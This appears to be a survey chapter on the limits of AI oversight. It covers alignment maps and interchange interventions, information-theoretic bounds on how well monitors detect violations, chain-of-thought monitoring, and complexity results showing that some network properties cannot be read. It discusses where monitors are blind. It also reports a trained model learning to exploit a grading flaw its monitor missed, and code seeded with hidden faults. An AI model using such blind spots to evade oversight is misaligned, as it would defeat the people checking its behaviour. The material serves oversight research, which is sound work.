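In this example, the *base* input is 0000 and the *source* input is 1010. The algorithm outputs "yes" for both, since $d_1$ and $d_2$ are both 0 for the base and both 1 for the source. An *interchange intervention* runs the algorithm on the base but sets $d_1$ to its value on the source. Now $d_1$ is 1 and $d_2$ is 0, so the output becomes "no".

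Suppose a network does the same task with a layer of two neurons, $s = d_1 + d_2$ and $t = d_2 - d_1$, and answers "yes" when $t$ is zero. The base input gives $(s,t) = (0,0)$ and the source input gives $(2,0)$. Copying either neuron from the source leaves $t$ at zero, so the network still answers "yes" and seems not to follow the algorithm. However, the overseer can recover $d_1$ as $(s-t)/2$ and $d_2$ as $(s+t)/2$. If it then replaces $d_1$ with its source value and converts back, the neurons become $(1,-1)$ and the network answers "no", as the algorithm does.

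The conversion is an *alignment map*, a reversible function $\phi$ that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates and sets some of them aside for each variable of the algorithm. If $S$ is the set of coordinates for the variable in question, the intervention puts

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\left(\phi(h_{\text{source}})_S,\ \phi(h_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\right)$$

in place of the base's activations, and the network carries on from there. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

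Nobody knows the right map for a real network in advance. *Distributed alignment search* learns one by training on many pairs of inputs until the swaps produce the algorithm's answers. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains, training adjusts only the map, while the network and the algorithm stay fixed. The map in the example is a rotation with a change of scale, and most studies allow only rotations or other linear maps.

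### Why a perfect map always exists

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They prove that any network then matches any algorithm for its task perfectly, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
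- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to give each variable its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The two-neuron network breaks the second assumption, since 0000 and 1100 both produce $(0,0)$, but transformers generally satisfy it. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, a transformer with random weights keeps different inputs distinct with probability 1. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that training preserves this property, and they found no two inputs with the same activations in billions of tests on six language models. The third assumption can fail in theory, because some models may be unable to make every token their top prediction, but in practice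 language models seem able to produce them all.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose a network gives each of the 16 possible inputs a different activation at some layer, and an algorithm has one variable to align with that layer. An alignment map can give the layer new coordinates, each of which identifies the input by itself. One coordinate stands for the variable and another is spare.

After a swap, the first coordinate identifies the source and the spare one still identifies the base. Of the 256 combinations of source and base, 240 mix two different inputs, so they never arise when the network runs normally. Each mixed combination determines the algorithm's output. The map can convert the combination back into any unused activation, so it is defined to use one from which the rest of the network produces that output. There are always enough of these, because a small enough change to an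 activation leaves the output the same, and each output therefore has a whole region of activations.

In effect, the map is a lookup table of 240 correct answers. The network only has to be able to produce each answer from some activation. The proof also requires the network to solve the task, but only when nothing is swapped, because the table supplies the answer for every mixed combination. A network that can't do the task at all could therefore still score well on interventions.

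### Experiments on untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity. The simplest swapped individual neurons, and the next were linear (rotations, possibly with a reflection). The most complex were reversible residual networks (RevNets), in which every step can be undone.

Their first task, *hierarchical equality*, replaces each bit of the four-bit task with a vector of four numbers. They trained small networks with three layers of 16 neurons to more than 99% accuracy, then trained maps on 1.28 million interventions and tested them on 10,000 new ones. Accuracy with linear maps dropped substantially at the third layer, which could suggest that the network no longer keeps the two equalities as separate variables there. The drop disappeared when they used a ten-layer RevNet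 as the map instead.

The most complex maps also reached over 80% in the best of five runs on networks whose weights still had their random starting values, although these networks had learned nothing about equality. Guessing would score about 50%.

The second task, *indirect object identification*, uses language models. A short text introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was introduced first or second, and then picks the other name. The models had 31 million to 410 million parameters and came from Pythia, a family with published checkpoints from throughout training.

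RevNet maps at the middle layer reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, at every size. They also matched the algorithm, less accurately, to the fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these small models' activations occupy fewer directions late in training, which makes the information harder to extract with the map. The random-weight result mostly held when they repeated the test with five other training runs of the largest model, but no map worked on one of those runs.

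Training the maps was sometimes slow and uneven. For the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the map's loss plateaued from about step 4,000 to step 6,000 and then suddenly fell. An overseer who stopped training at step 5,000 would have reported that the algorithm didn't match the model.

The complexity of the map was more informative than its accuracy. The largest model starts to learn the task around step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet matched the model almost perfectly at every checkpoint, even before training. One- and two-layer RevNets reached a perfect match only as training went on. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own and came close to a perfect match only at the end. Training seems to put the relevant information into a form that a simpler map can use, much as a model's layers can make a property readable by a simpler probe.

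Sutter and colleagues also tested networks whose algorithms they knew. The statement "(A and B) or (B and C)" is logically the same as "B and (A or C)", but the two versions suggest different intermediate steps. The researchers trained a network so that its second layer held the intermediate results of one version, then tested that layer for both. Linear maps matched the trained version perfectly and scored about 75% on the other. In a second network, trained on the other version, linear maps scored about 65% on the version it was not trained on. RevNets matched both versions almost perfectly in both networks. An overseer using a RevNet could not have told which algorithm the network used, although the intervention test is supposed to determine this.

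### Overfitting and new inputs

Sutter and colleagues concede that the map in their proof amounts to extreme overfitting. It is a lookup table, so there is no reason to expect it to work on inputs it doesn't list. Yet the maps they trained did work on test inputs that weren't in the training data, and the theorem doesn't explain why.

For the language models, part of the explanation is that the test sentences were new but the names in them were not. When the training and test sentences used different sets of names, no map worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, a RevNet still matched the algorithm perfectly and a linear map did reasonably well. The match with the untrained model therefore seems to have depended on names in the map's training sentences, much as a probe can pass a control task by memorising words. This result covers only one model and one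 layer, but it is encouraging that changing the test set separated the trained network from the untrained one.

Familiar names can't explain the results on hierarchical equality, because every test input consisted of new random numbers. The RevNet must have learned something general, and it most likely learned to compare the vectors itself. If so, it resembles the probe that multiplies two numbers the model received but did not multiply.

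The maps also failed in a case where the theorem guarantees success. One algorithm for hierarchical equality has a single variable that stores the first vector. RevNet maps for it stayed near 50%, and even on their own 1.28 million training examples they scored no more than 55%. With only 1,000 training examples, a RevNet scored over 99% on those examples, so it could memorise a small set of examples but not a large one. The network had kept all the inputs distinct, but some were very close together. In its first layer, the closest two inputs with the same pair of equalities were about 0.0006 apart, compared with 0.011 for inputs whose equalities differed. A limit on computing power therefore protects an overseer from some false matches, but it also means that a failed search is weak evidence that the variable is missing.

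### Restricting the map to linear functions

A linear map can't hold an arbitrary lookup table, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The usual justification for considering only linear maps is the *linear representation hypothesis*, that networks encode information in linear subspaces, where it can be recovered with weighted sums of the activations. If the hypothesis is false for some variable, a linear search will miss that variable. Allowing nonlinear maps removes that risk but makes a perfect match nearly meaningless, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between linear and nonlinear maps. Penalizing the map's complexity, as a codelength does for a probe, would at least make the trade-off explicit.

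Some small recurrent networks provide evidence against the hypothesis in its general form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. An activation's direction identifies the symbol and the activation's magnitude gives the symbol's position, so symbols at different positions can share one line. The evidence is weaker for large language models. Researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix, but a circle can still lie in a two-dimensional linear subspace. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in a pretrained large language model where a variable that affects behaviour is encoded nonlinearly.

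Linear maps can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("The woman next to the counter are"). They found a linear map that produces this behaviour in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model.

For example, suppose one coordinate, $g$, is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, and has no effect on the verb. Another, $n$, is negative when the model will choose a singular verb and positive when it will choose a plural one. Every subject in the test is singular, with $n = -1$. The map keeps $g$ and replaces $n$ with $n - g$. A masculine subject becomes $(-1, 0)$, and swapping in a feminine $g$ gives $(1, 0)$. Inverting the map gives $n = 0 + 1 = 1$, so the verb becomes plural. Gender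 now appears to control the verb, but only because the map connected the two. *Parasite Features* proves that a linear map like this exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. A version with stricter conditions covers rotations.

The same thing happened with a more plausible hypothesis. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might keep a variable for the carried 1. If so, swapping in the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates succeeded. Yet deleting those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs left it at about 99.1%. Models can compensate for a deletion, so this isn't conclusive, but it strongly suggests that the model hardly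 uses these dimensions to add.

Geometry also helped distinguish the false variables from real ones. When the model really uses a variable, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, its ordinary activations already lie in the region that produces the matching verb. For the false variables, the inputs differed along one direction and the answers changed along another, at right angles to it.

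### What a successful intervention establishes

Geiger and colleagues give the best reply on behalf of causal abstraction. They accept the 2025 theorem and compare it to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who showed that loose definitions make it trivially easy for a physical system to count as running a program. They point out that even a contrived map gives real control over a network, since it specifies how to make the network behave as if two shapes were different while leaving the other variables alone. They find it hard to see what more an explanation of one fixed set of behaviour would need.

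Usually, though, people want an explanation to predict behaviour in new cases. If a child solves the equality puzzle with shapes and faces by comparing the pairs, they should also solve it with arrows. Geiger and colleagues argue that a map is likely to support such predictions only if it follows how the system works. They cite research in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

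This seems to be the right test, and the experiment with new names is a small example of it. But fresh inputs of the same kind aren't enough, as the equality results show. The reply also leaves open which maps to allow, and Geiger and colleagues expect the answer to differ between kinds of system.

Suppose an overseer suspects that a model answers hinted questions by first deciding whether to trust the expert, and a RevNet map matches that algorithm on every test swap. The overseer has learned that some activations make the model follow the hint and others make it ignore it, and can now switch between them on similar prompts. That could be useful for controlling the model, but it doesn't show that the model ever makes a decision about trust. If the same kind of map did as well on a copy of the model with random weights, the match would be no evidence for the suspicion. If it failed on the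 copy but worked on the trained model, with experts and subjects that the map wasn't trained on, the overseer would have some reason to believe the suspicion was correct.

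## Upper limits on detection by a restricted monitor

An overseer can err by finding an algorithm in an untrained network or by missing a behaviour that occurs. Comparing what a monitor sees when a model misbehaves with what it sees when the model behaves well gives an upper limit on how well any monitor can detect the misbehaviour. If the two look nearly alike, even a monitor with unlimited knowledge and computing power can do little better than guess. The same method gives a stricter upper limit for monitors with limited knowledge or computing power.

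### Total variation distance

Suppose a monitor receives one of three signals, with these frequencies.

| Signal | Clean cases | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 60% | 20% |
| Amber | 30% | 30% |
| Red | 10% | 50% |

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. Here it is 0.4, because red appears in 50% of violations and 10% of clean cases, and no other set of signals differs by more. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the general definition and an equivalent formula:

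$$\text{TV}(P_0,P_1) = \sup_A\left|P_0(A)-P_1(A)\right| = \tfrac12\int\left|dP_0-dP_1\right|.$$

For a list of separate signals, the integral is the sum of the absolute differences, so the example gives ½(0.4 + 0 + 0.4). The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common.

### The limit on balanced accuracy

Let $P_0$ be the distribution of what a monitor $M$ observes in clean cases and $P_1$ the distribution in violations, and let $A$ be the set of observations it approves. The monitor correctly approves a share $P_0(A)$ of the clean cases and correctly blocks a share $1-P_1(A)$ of the violations, so

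$$\text{BA}(M) = \tfrac12\left[P_0(A) + 1 - P_1(A)\right] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\left[P_0(A)-P_1(A)\right] \le \tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\text{TV}(P_0,P_1).$$

This is Xu's whole proof in *The Oversight Gap*. A randomized monitor is an average of deterministic ones, so it can't exceed the limit either. The best monitor reaches the limit exactly by approving an observation whenever it is more likely in clean cases than in violations. In the example, it approves green, blocks red and can treat amber either way, for a balanced accuracy of 70%.

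Xu applies the result to transcripts, but the proof works for any observation, including activations. For a probe that reads 4,096 activations, $A$ is a region of a 4,096-dimensional space. The result also lets us infer a minimum distance between two groups' activations from a probe's performance. The first section's probe caught 80% of motivated responses and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, so the distance must be at least 0.7, give or take sampling error.

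As with mutual information, the limit for activations can't be higher than the limit for the prompt and text that determine them.

Collecting more observations can raise the limit, though sometimes slowly. Srivastava shows that the distance for $m$ independent observations is at most $1-(1-\text{TV})^m$, where TV is the distance for one observation. Suppose a safe model and an unsafe one behave differently on only one test input in 1,000. The distance is at most 0.001 for one random test and at most 0.095 for 100, so no monitor of those 100 tests could tell the models apart with a balanced accuracy above 54.8%. If the distance for one observation is zero, it stays at zero for any number of observations.

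An overseer who only wants to know a model's average harm, not which cases are violations, can make up for a weak probe with more data. Srivastava proves that the number of deployment samples sufficient for a given precision grows as $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is twice the probe's balanced accuracy minus 1. This number is 16 times as large for a probe with 60% balanced accuracy as for one with 90%.

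### Limits for a class of monitors

Suppose the overseer can use only monitors from some class $\mathcal{H}$, such as linear probes. Each monitor approves some share of the clean cases and some share of the violations. Xu's restricted distance, $\text{TV}_\mathcal{H}$, is the supremum of the first share minus the second over all monitors in the class.

The same proof, with only these sets allowed, shows that the best balanced accuracy in the class is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\text{TV}_\mathcal{H}$. The shortfall of any monitor in the class then splits into three parts, none of them negative:

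$$1-\text{BA}(M) = \underbrace{\tfrac12-\tfrac12\text{TV}}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12\left(\text{TV}-\text{TV}_\mathcal{H}\right)}_{\text{knowledge}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12+\tfrac12\text{TV}_\mathcal{H}-\text{BA}(M)}_{\text{utilisation}}.$$

Suppose the distance is 0.8, the restricted distance is 0.5 and the monitor in use has a balanced accuracy of 0.65. No monitor could exceed 0.90, and no monitor in the class could exceed 0.75. The shortfall of 0.35 from perfect accuracy consists of an irreducible part of 0.10, a knowledge part of 0.15 and a utilisation part of 0.10.

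The exclusive-or from an earlier section is an example with activations. Suppose a case is a violation if the expert and the model disagree, and the activations hold one bit for each of their choices. The two bits determine the label, so the distance is 1. A linear probe has a single flat boundary, which can at best separate one of the four combinations from the other three. It might catch every violation but wrongly flag half of the clean cases. The restricted distance for linear probes is therefore 0.5, and their limit is 75%.

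The missing 25 points count as "knowledge", although the probe lacks a nonlinear stage and not a fact.

The split between knowledge and utilisation also depends on the choice of class, so, as with usable information, it means little until the overseer specifies $\mathcal{H}$. A badly trained linear probe has a utilisation shortfall if $\mathcal{H}$ contains all linear probes, but if $\mathcal{H}$ contains only that probe, its utilisation shortfall is zero by definition and the difference is counted in the knowledge part.

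### Why the distance is hard to measure

An overseer needs both distances and the monitor's accuracy to calculate the split. *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) explains that no estimator of the unrestricted distance works for every pair of distributions. With continuous data such as activations, two finite samples will almost never share a point, even if they come from the same distribution. A rule that accepts exactly the points in the first sample then separates the two samples perfectly, so the estimated distance is 1 even though the true distance is 0.

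Restricting the class removes this problem. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives a guarantee for a distance restricted to classifiers of finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of points the class can label in every possible way. A linear probe with 4,096 inputs has a VC dimension of 4,097, so an overseer with enough examples can estimate what linear probes could achieve, provided that finding the best one doesn't take too much computation. The idea is much older than AI oversight. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015) describes a similar measure, the H-divergence, and credits it to work by Kifer and colleagues in 2004 and by Ben-David and colleagues.

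An overseer can often estimate the utilisation part from data, but usually can't tell how much of the rest is irreducible. Xu avoided this problem by building a test in which the distance is known.

### Nine language models and a 20-line check

In Xu's test, an AI service holds personal data for several customers. A user asks for a detail such as a delivery address, and the service's assistant gives one. A language model monitor reads the exchange and must block it if the detail belongs to another customer.

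Each of the 40 kinds of detail has a pool of four values that look equally plausible. In the basic version, Xu draws two values from the pool and tosses a coin to decide which one belongs to the user. The value shown then has the same distribution whether or not there is a leak, so the distance is exactly 0. In the graded version, the leaked value comes from the wrong pool with probability $\lambda$, so the assistant might give a blood group as the delivery address. The distance is then exactly $\lambda$.

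An earlier version shows how easily a claim of zero distance can be wrong. Xu had written the pairs of values by hand, and in 25 of 28 comparable pairs the other customer's value was larger, higher-ranking or later. A monitor could therefore beat chance without looking at what the user had asked for, even though two language models had checked all 40 pairs and agreed that nobody could detect a leak from a single exchange. Three of the original findings no longer held once the coin toss replaced the handwritten pairs.

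The nine monitors ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind current models. Xu compared them with a 20-line program that checks whether the stated value is in the pool for the requested detail. The table gives balanced accuracy as a percentage.

| Leaked value | Limit | 20-line check | Mean of the language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn like the user's own | 50 | 50 | About 50 |
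| Always the wrong kind of detail | 100 | 100 | 60.9 |
| Always one designated value of the right kind | 100 | 50 | 49.8 |

In the first row the models are at chance, which is the best anyone can do. In the last row the distance is 1, but a monitor can use it only if it knows which value the test designated. Xu therefore attributes the whole 50-point shortfall to missing knowledge rather than limited computing power. A monitor trained on a few labelled cases of each kind could probably learn the designated values.

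In the middle row, Xu counts the whole shortfall as utilisation, because any of these models presumably knows that a blood group is not an address. This rests on an argument about what the models know rather than a measurement of the restricted distance, but a follow-up test supports it. When Xu added an instruction to check whether the stated value was the right kind for the requested detail, the average for the seven models tested both ways rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap to 100%. On the version with zero distance, the same instruction left them at chance (50.3% before and 49.2% after), as the theorem requires.

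Most of the failure therefore came from the instructions rather than a lack of capacity. The weights were the same in both conditions, and the missing procedure was trivial to compute. Xu also found no clear relationship between a model's general capability and its gap (rank correlation 0.15), although nine models are too few to rule out a moderate one. The remaining 16.2 points are still unexplained, and limited capability could account for some of them.

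An overseer should hesitate to conclude from a low score that a monitor is too small. But the test was designed to be easy, so it provides little evidence about behaviours that take a long computation to detect, where a better instruction can't supply computation that the monitor doesn't have.

The irreducible part is fixed only for a given observation, so an overseer can reduce it by observing something else. Xu went back to the zero-distance version and ran the nine models again on the same request, with the other customer's data changed. If a model's answer also changes, the answer depended on data the model should not have used.

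| What the monitor sees | No comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5 | 50.4 |
| Two runs | 65.8 | 90.0 |
| One run and the user's true value (six models) | 68.2 | 100 |

In the top right cell, the instruction told models to imagine the second run and compare. Xu recorded the values that seven of the models imagined, and these matched the real ones 1.2% of the time. Guessing from the pool would have matched 25% of the time. The models did worse because they usually repeated the value they had just seen. Mirtaheri and Belkin's rerun without the hint provides the same kind of evidence as Xu's second run, and both require knowing what to change.

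The remedy doesn't work for every behaviour. For detecting whether an assistant had simply agreed with the user's stated opinion, two runs and a rule averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o did worse with the rule (89%) than without it (99%).

### Monitors of reasoning text

Anwar and colleagues derive limits of a similar kind for monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the reasoning, $O$ the output and $Y$ a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. They compare the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning with the best one that reads only the prompt. The gain in accuracy, $\delta$, satisfies

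$$0\le\delta\le\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z|X)}.$$

The conditional mutual information $I(Y;Z|X)$ measures how much the reasoning reveals about the property to someone who already has the prompt. The formula uses nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If the reasoning provides 0.02 nats, the gain in accuracy is at most $\sqrt{0.04}=0.2$, so a prompt-only monitor with 70% accuracy could reach at most 90% by also reading the reasoning.

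The proof starts from the fact that the best monitor always names the most likely label. Reading the reasoning changes the label probabilities, and accuracy can't rise by more than the sum of the absolute changes. By Pinsker's inequality, this sum is at most the square root of twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new probabilities and the old. The average of that divergence over all prompts and reasoning is the mutual information.

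The first step makes the limit twice as large as necessary. The probability of a single label can rise by at most the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes. The limit is therefore $\sqrt{I(Y;Z|X)/2}$, or 0.1 in the example. Some cases come very close to this limit. If the reasoning lets a monitor predict a fair coin correctly 60% of the time instead of 50%, it carries 0.0201 nats, so the limit is 0.1003 and the actual gain is 0.1.

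Neither version of the argument depends on $Z$ being text, so $Z$ could also stand for activations.

If the reasoning carries no information about the property, the limit is zero. Anwar and colleagues use this to prove the first section's point that information about the output is necessary for a gain but not sufficient. They split that information into two parts:

$$I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X).$$

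Neither term can be negative, so reasoning that carries no information about the output carries none about the property. But all of the information may be in the last term, which covers details irrelevant to the property, such as a program's variable names.

Even information about the property itself may not improve accuracy. Suppose 5% of programs cheat, and the reasoning can be used to single out a tenth of all programs, of which 32% cheat, compared with only 2% of the rest. "Not cheating" is still the most likely verdict for every program, so the best possible accuracy stays at 95%. But an overseer who flagged the suspicious tenth would catch 64% of the cheating, with a balanced accuracy of about 78%. A theory about plain accuracy can therefore miss most of a monitor's value when the behaviour is rare.

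### The information gap and the elicitation error

A practical monitor has to do two things that the ideal one does perfectly. It predicts the output from the reasoning, using some distribution $q$ in place of the model's true distribution $\pi$, and it judges the property from the output, using its own judgement $v$ in place of the correct one, $g$. Anwar and colleagues prove that its accuracy is within $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ of the ideal monitor's, where

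$$\epsilon \le \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot|X,Z)\,\|\,q(\cdot|X,Z)\right)\right]}_{\text{information gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}\left(g(\cdot|X,O)\,\|\,v(\cdot|X,O)\right)\right]}_{\text{elicitation error}}.$$

With an information gap of 0.01 nats and an elicitation error of 0.03, the monitor loses at most 0.28 in accuracy. The two errors add because the monitor makes the two predictions one after the other. Looking only at the final verdict can't increase the combined error.

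This bound is numerically weak. It is vacuous once the errors add up to half a nat, and the information gap covers the whole output, including parts that don't affect the property. A monitor that is off by 0.01 nats on each token of a 500-token program has an information gap of 5 nats, but it might still detect cheating reliably. The bound is more useful for sorting a monitor's mistakes into two kinds with different remedies.

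A copy of the monitored model has no information gap, because it predicts the output exactly as the model itself does, but it can still misjudge the property it is monitoring for. Anwar and colleagues expect this elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models. One of their own monitors, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had a large elicitation error when judging whether solutions to mathematics problems were honest attempts or exploited a flaw in the grading. At first it wrongly flagged 53.1% of the honest attempts. A new prompt that described the flaw and asked for clear evidence reduced this to 13.4%.

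As with Xu's monitors, better instructions substantially improved the monitor without any change to the weights, but they did not make it reliable. In one of three runs that trained a model partly on this monitor's approval, the model still learned to exploit the flaw, and the monitor's accuracy collapsed.

The theory also assumes that the property depends only on the prompt and the output. Anwar and colleagues say the theory may not apply to properties of the model or its computation, and that it does not account for how easy the information is to decode. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's hint experiment, for example, the prompt alone determines whether the hint changes the answer, so under the theory, reading anything else adds no information. A real overseer may still learn a lot from the reasoning or the activations, and usable information would be the better measure in that case.

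### States that a monitor cannot tell apart

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) asks, without using probabilities, which pairs of situations an observer can tell apart. Every observer has a *partition*, which groups together the situations that look identical to it. The observer must reach the same verdict for every situation in a group.

A linear probe turns 4,096 activations into one score. Changing the activations in any direction at right angles to the probe's weights leaves the score unchanged, and there are 4,095 independent directions like this. Two prompts with different scores must therefore have different activations, but two with the same score may or may not. Mahran concludes that a probe can't prove that a distinction is absent if it gives the same score to different states that the model can produce. A null result proves absence only if the probe loses no information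 from the activations it reads, and then only for those activations.

An overseer usually trains a probe instead of picking one at random. A thorough search that finds no working linear probe is better evidence than a single probe's failure, and it suggests that the restricted distance for linear probes is near zero. The unrestricted distance could still be 1. A successful probe shows only that the activations differ, and it may have computed the property itself, as in the multiplication example.

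By the same reasoning, two monitors together can tell a pair of situations apart if either can, so adding a second helps only if it can tell apart a pair that the first cannot. Mahran's example is a set of worked solutions, each with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. A judge who reads only the answers sorts the 20 possibilities into ten groups. A second judge who also reads only the answers adds nothing, but if the second reads only the reasoning, the two judges together can distinguish all 20.

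Total variation distance measures the benefit of giving a monitor more information. Suppose the violation is flawed reasoning, and each answer is equally common in valid and flawed solutions. Judges who read only answers can then reach at most 50% accuracy, however many there are. Adding one who reads the reasoning raises that limit to 100%.

Mahran's theory idealises observers in several ways. It treats two situations as either identical or different to an observer, whereas real probes give noisy scores that differ by degrees. It assumes that the same input always gets the same reply, so any randomness has to be included in the input as a seed. Some results also assume that the evaluator tries every possible input, which is infeasible. The theory sets no limit on computation, so an observer can apply any function to what it perceives, however long that would take. The point about null results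 depends on almost none of these assumptions, because it holds for any fixed function of the activations.

A second monitor can separate cases that the first merges without improving detection, because the new distinctions can be irrelevant to the behaviour. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) tested 24 language models from nine families as monitors of code. Each model gave continuous suspicion scores to 1,375 short Python programs, 172 of which contained a deliberate hidden fault. Monitors with scores this fine will nearly always separate some programs that another monitor merges. But pairs of more skilled monitors gained less over their better member (a rank correlation of −0.66). Panels chosen for low correlation between their members' scores never beat the single best monitor on new data.

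Jha set out to extend earlier work, which had found that panels of differently prompted copies of one model usually beat a single stronger model at about the same cost. Jha's results suggest that such panels work best when their members are weak. Skilled monitors agreed because they found the same faults, while weak ones disagreed largely because they made different mistakes. Pairing models from different families gave no detectable benefit. In an earlier pool of 22 monitors, models from the same family had agreed significantly more than models from different families, but the difference was no longer significant after Jha added two more monitors.

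Model size was a poor predictor of monitoring performance. On a scale where random guessing scores 0.05 and a perfect monitor scores 1, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 scored 0.166, although no model in the pool was larger, while a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.803.

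## Hardness proofs, and what a stronger helper can change

The statistical limits in the previous section hold even for a monitor with unlimited computing time. Computer scientists can also show that some properties cannot be computed by any polynomial-time program, even when the activations fully determine them. These proofs rest on unproved assumptions and concern networks that could exist but may be quite unlike the ones companies train. Other results show how a weak overseer could safely use a much stronger helper.

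### A property that no fast program can read

Suppose $f$ is a one-way function that maps different inputs to different outputs. A layer's activations hold $f(x)$ and $r$, where $x$ and $r$ are random bit strings of the same length. The label is 1 if $x$ has an odd number of 1s at the positions where $r$ has a 1. If $x = 1011$ and $r = 0110$, those positions hold 0 and 1, so the label is 1.

The activations determine the label, because only one $x$ gives $f(x)$. But Goldreich and Levin proved in 1989 that anyone with a polynomial-time program for guessing this label noticeably better than a coin toss could use it to recover $x$ from $f(x)$. If $f$ is one-way, no such program exists. The mutual information between the activations and the label is 1 bit, and the usable information for polynomial-time readers is practically zero. (One-way functions that sometimes repeat an output lead to much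 the same result by a longer argument.)

This is worse for the overseer than the earlier encrypted messages. A fast program containing the private key could read those, but here there is no key, so no fast program can extract the information.

A multilayer network can carry out the computation of any logic circuit, so if one-way functions exist, networks with a one-way layer exist too. Training may not produce them, though, because it changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, and part of a one-way function probably doesn't help a model predict anything. For instance, the transformers that Finzi and colleagues trained on the scrambling rule 30 learned no pattern.

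The example is also contrived. Its $x$ can't come from the prompt, because the overseer could then read it there and work out the label. And the model's later layers can't extract the label from this layer. They run quickly, so if they could extract it, a copy of them would be the fast reader that the theorem rules out. Therefore, a fast reader exists for any property that later layers extract from a layer and use, but the overseer still has to find it.

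Finding the structure in a trained network could be infeasible. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account of the Alignment Research Center's plans by one of its researchers, notes that most cryptographers believe *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. This scrambles programs so that no polynomial-time observer can tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs that behave identically. According to the account, if someone scrambled a model's weights this way, standard analysis of the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. The centre proposes to avoid this problem by watching the network during training and recording each piece of structure as it forms.

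### Which questions about a network are hard

An overseer may also want to know why a network gave a particular verdict. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues worked out how computationally hard it is to answer several such questions. They studied classifiers whose inputs and verdicts are all yes-or-no.

| Question | Linear classifier | Multilayer network |
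|---|---|---|
| Can flipping at most $k$ inputs change the verdict? | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs settle the verdict by themselves? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Do some $k$ inputs settle the verdict by themselves? | Polynomial time | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the rest give "yes"? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Suppose a linear classifier outputs "yes" when $5a+3b+2c+d \ge 6$, and that $a$ and $b$ are 1 while $c$ and $d$ are 0. The score is 8. To find the smallest change that produces a "no", we flip inputs in order of how much each flip lowers the score, starting with the largest drop. Flipping $a$ lowers the score to 3, so one flip is enough. To test whether $a$ and $b$ guarantee the "yes", we keep them fixed and set the other inputs to the values that give the lowest score. The score is still 8, so they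 do. Input $a$ alone doesn't, because the score could fall to 5. Both methods remain fast with thousands of inputs.

They fail for a multilayer network because the effect of one flip depends on the others. Such a network can encode any logical formula, outputting "yes" exactly when the inputs satisfy it. Deciding whether any flips will turn a "no" into a "yes" then means deciding whether the formula has a solution, which is the standard *NP-complete* problem. A proposed solution is easy to check, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case. For a *coNP-complete* problem, a counterexample is easy to check instead. At the next level, $\Sigma_2^p$, even checking a proposed solution is hard, since it means solving a coNP-complete problem.

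Counting the settings that give "yes" is hard even for the linear classifier. With $a$ fixed at 1, there are only eight settings of the other inputs, and seven give "yes". With 100 free inputs there are $2^{100}$ settings, and nobody knows a fast exact method that works for every such classifier. For either kind of classifier, checking 10,000 random settings usually gives the share of "yes" settings to within a percentage point, but it will almost certainly miss a verdict that occurs once in a billion settings.

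These results give linear probes one advantage, because an overseer can quickly find out which inputs produced a probe's alarm but may be unable to do the same for the output of the model it monitors. Barceló and colleagues also prove that some questions are harder for deep networks than for shallow ones. Their measure doesn't show whether a person would understand the answer, and they don't claim that it captures what people mean by interpretability.

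### Finding circuits with guarantees

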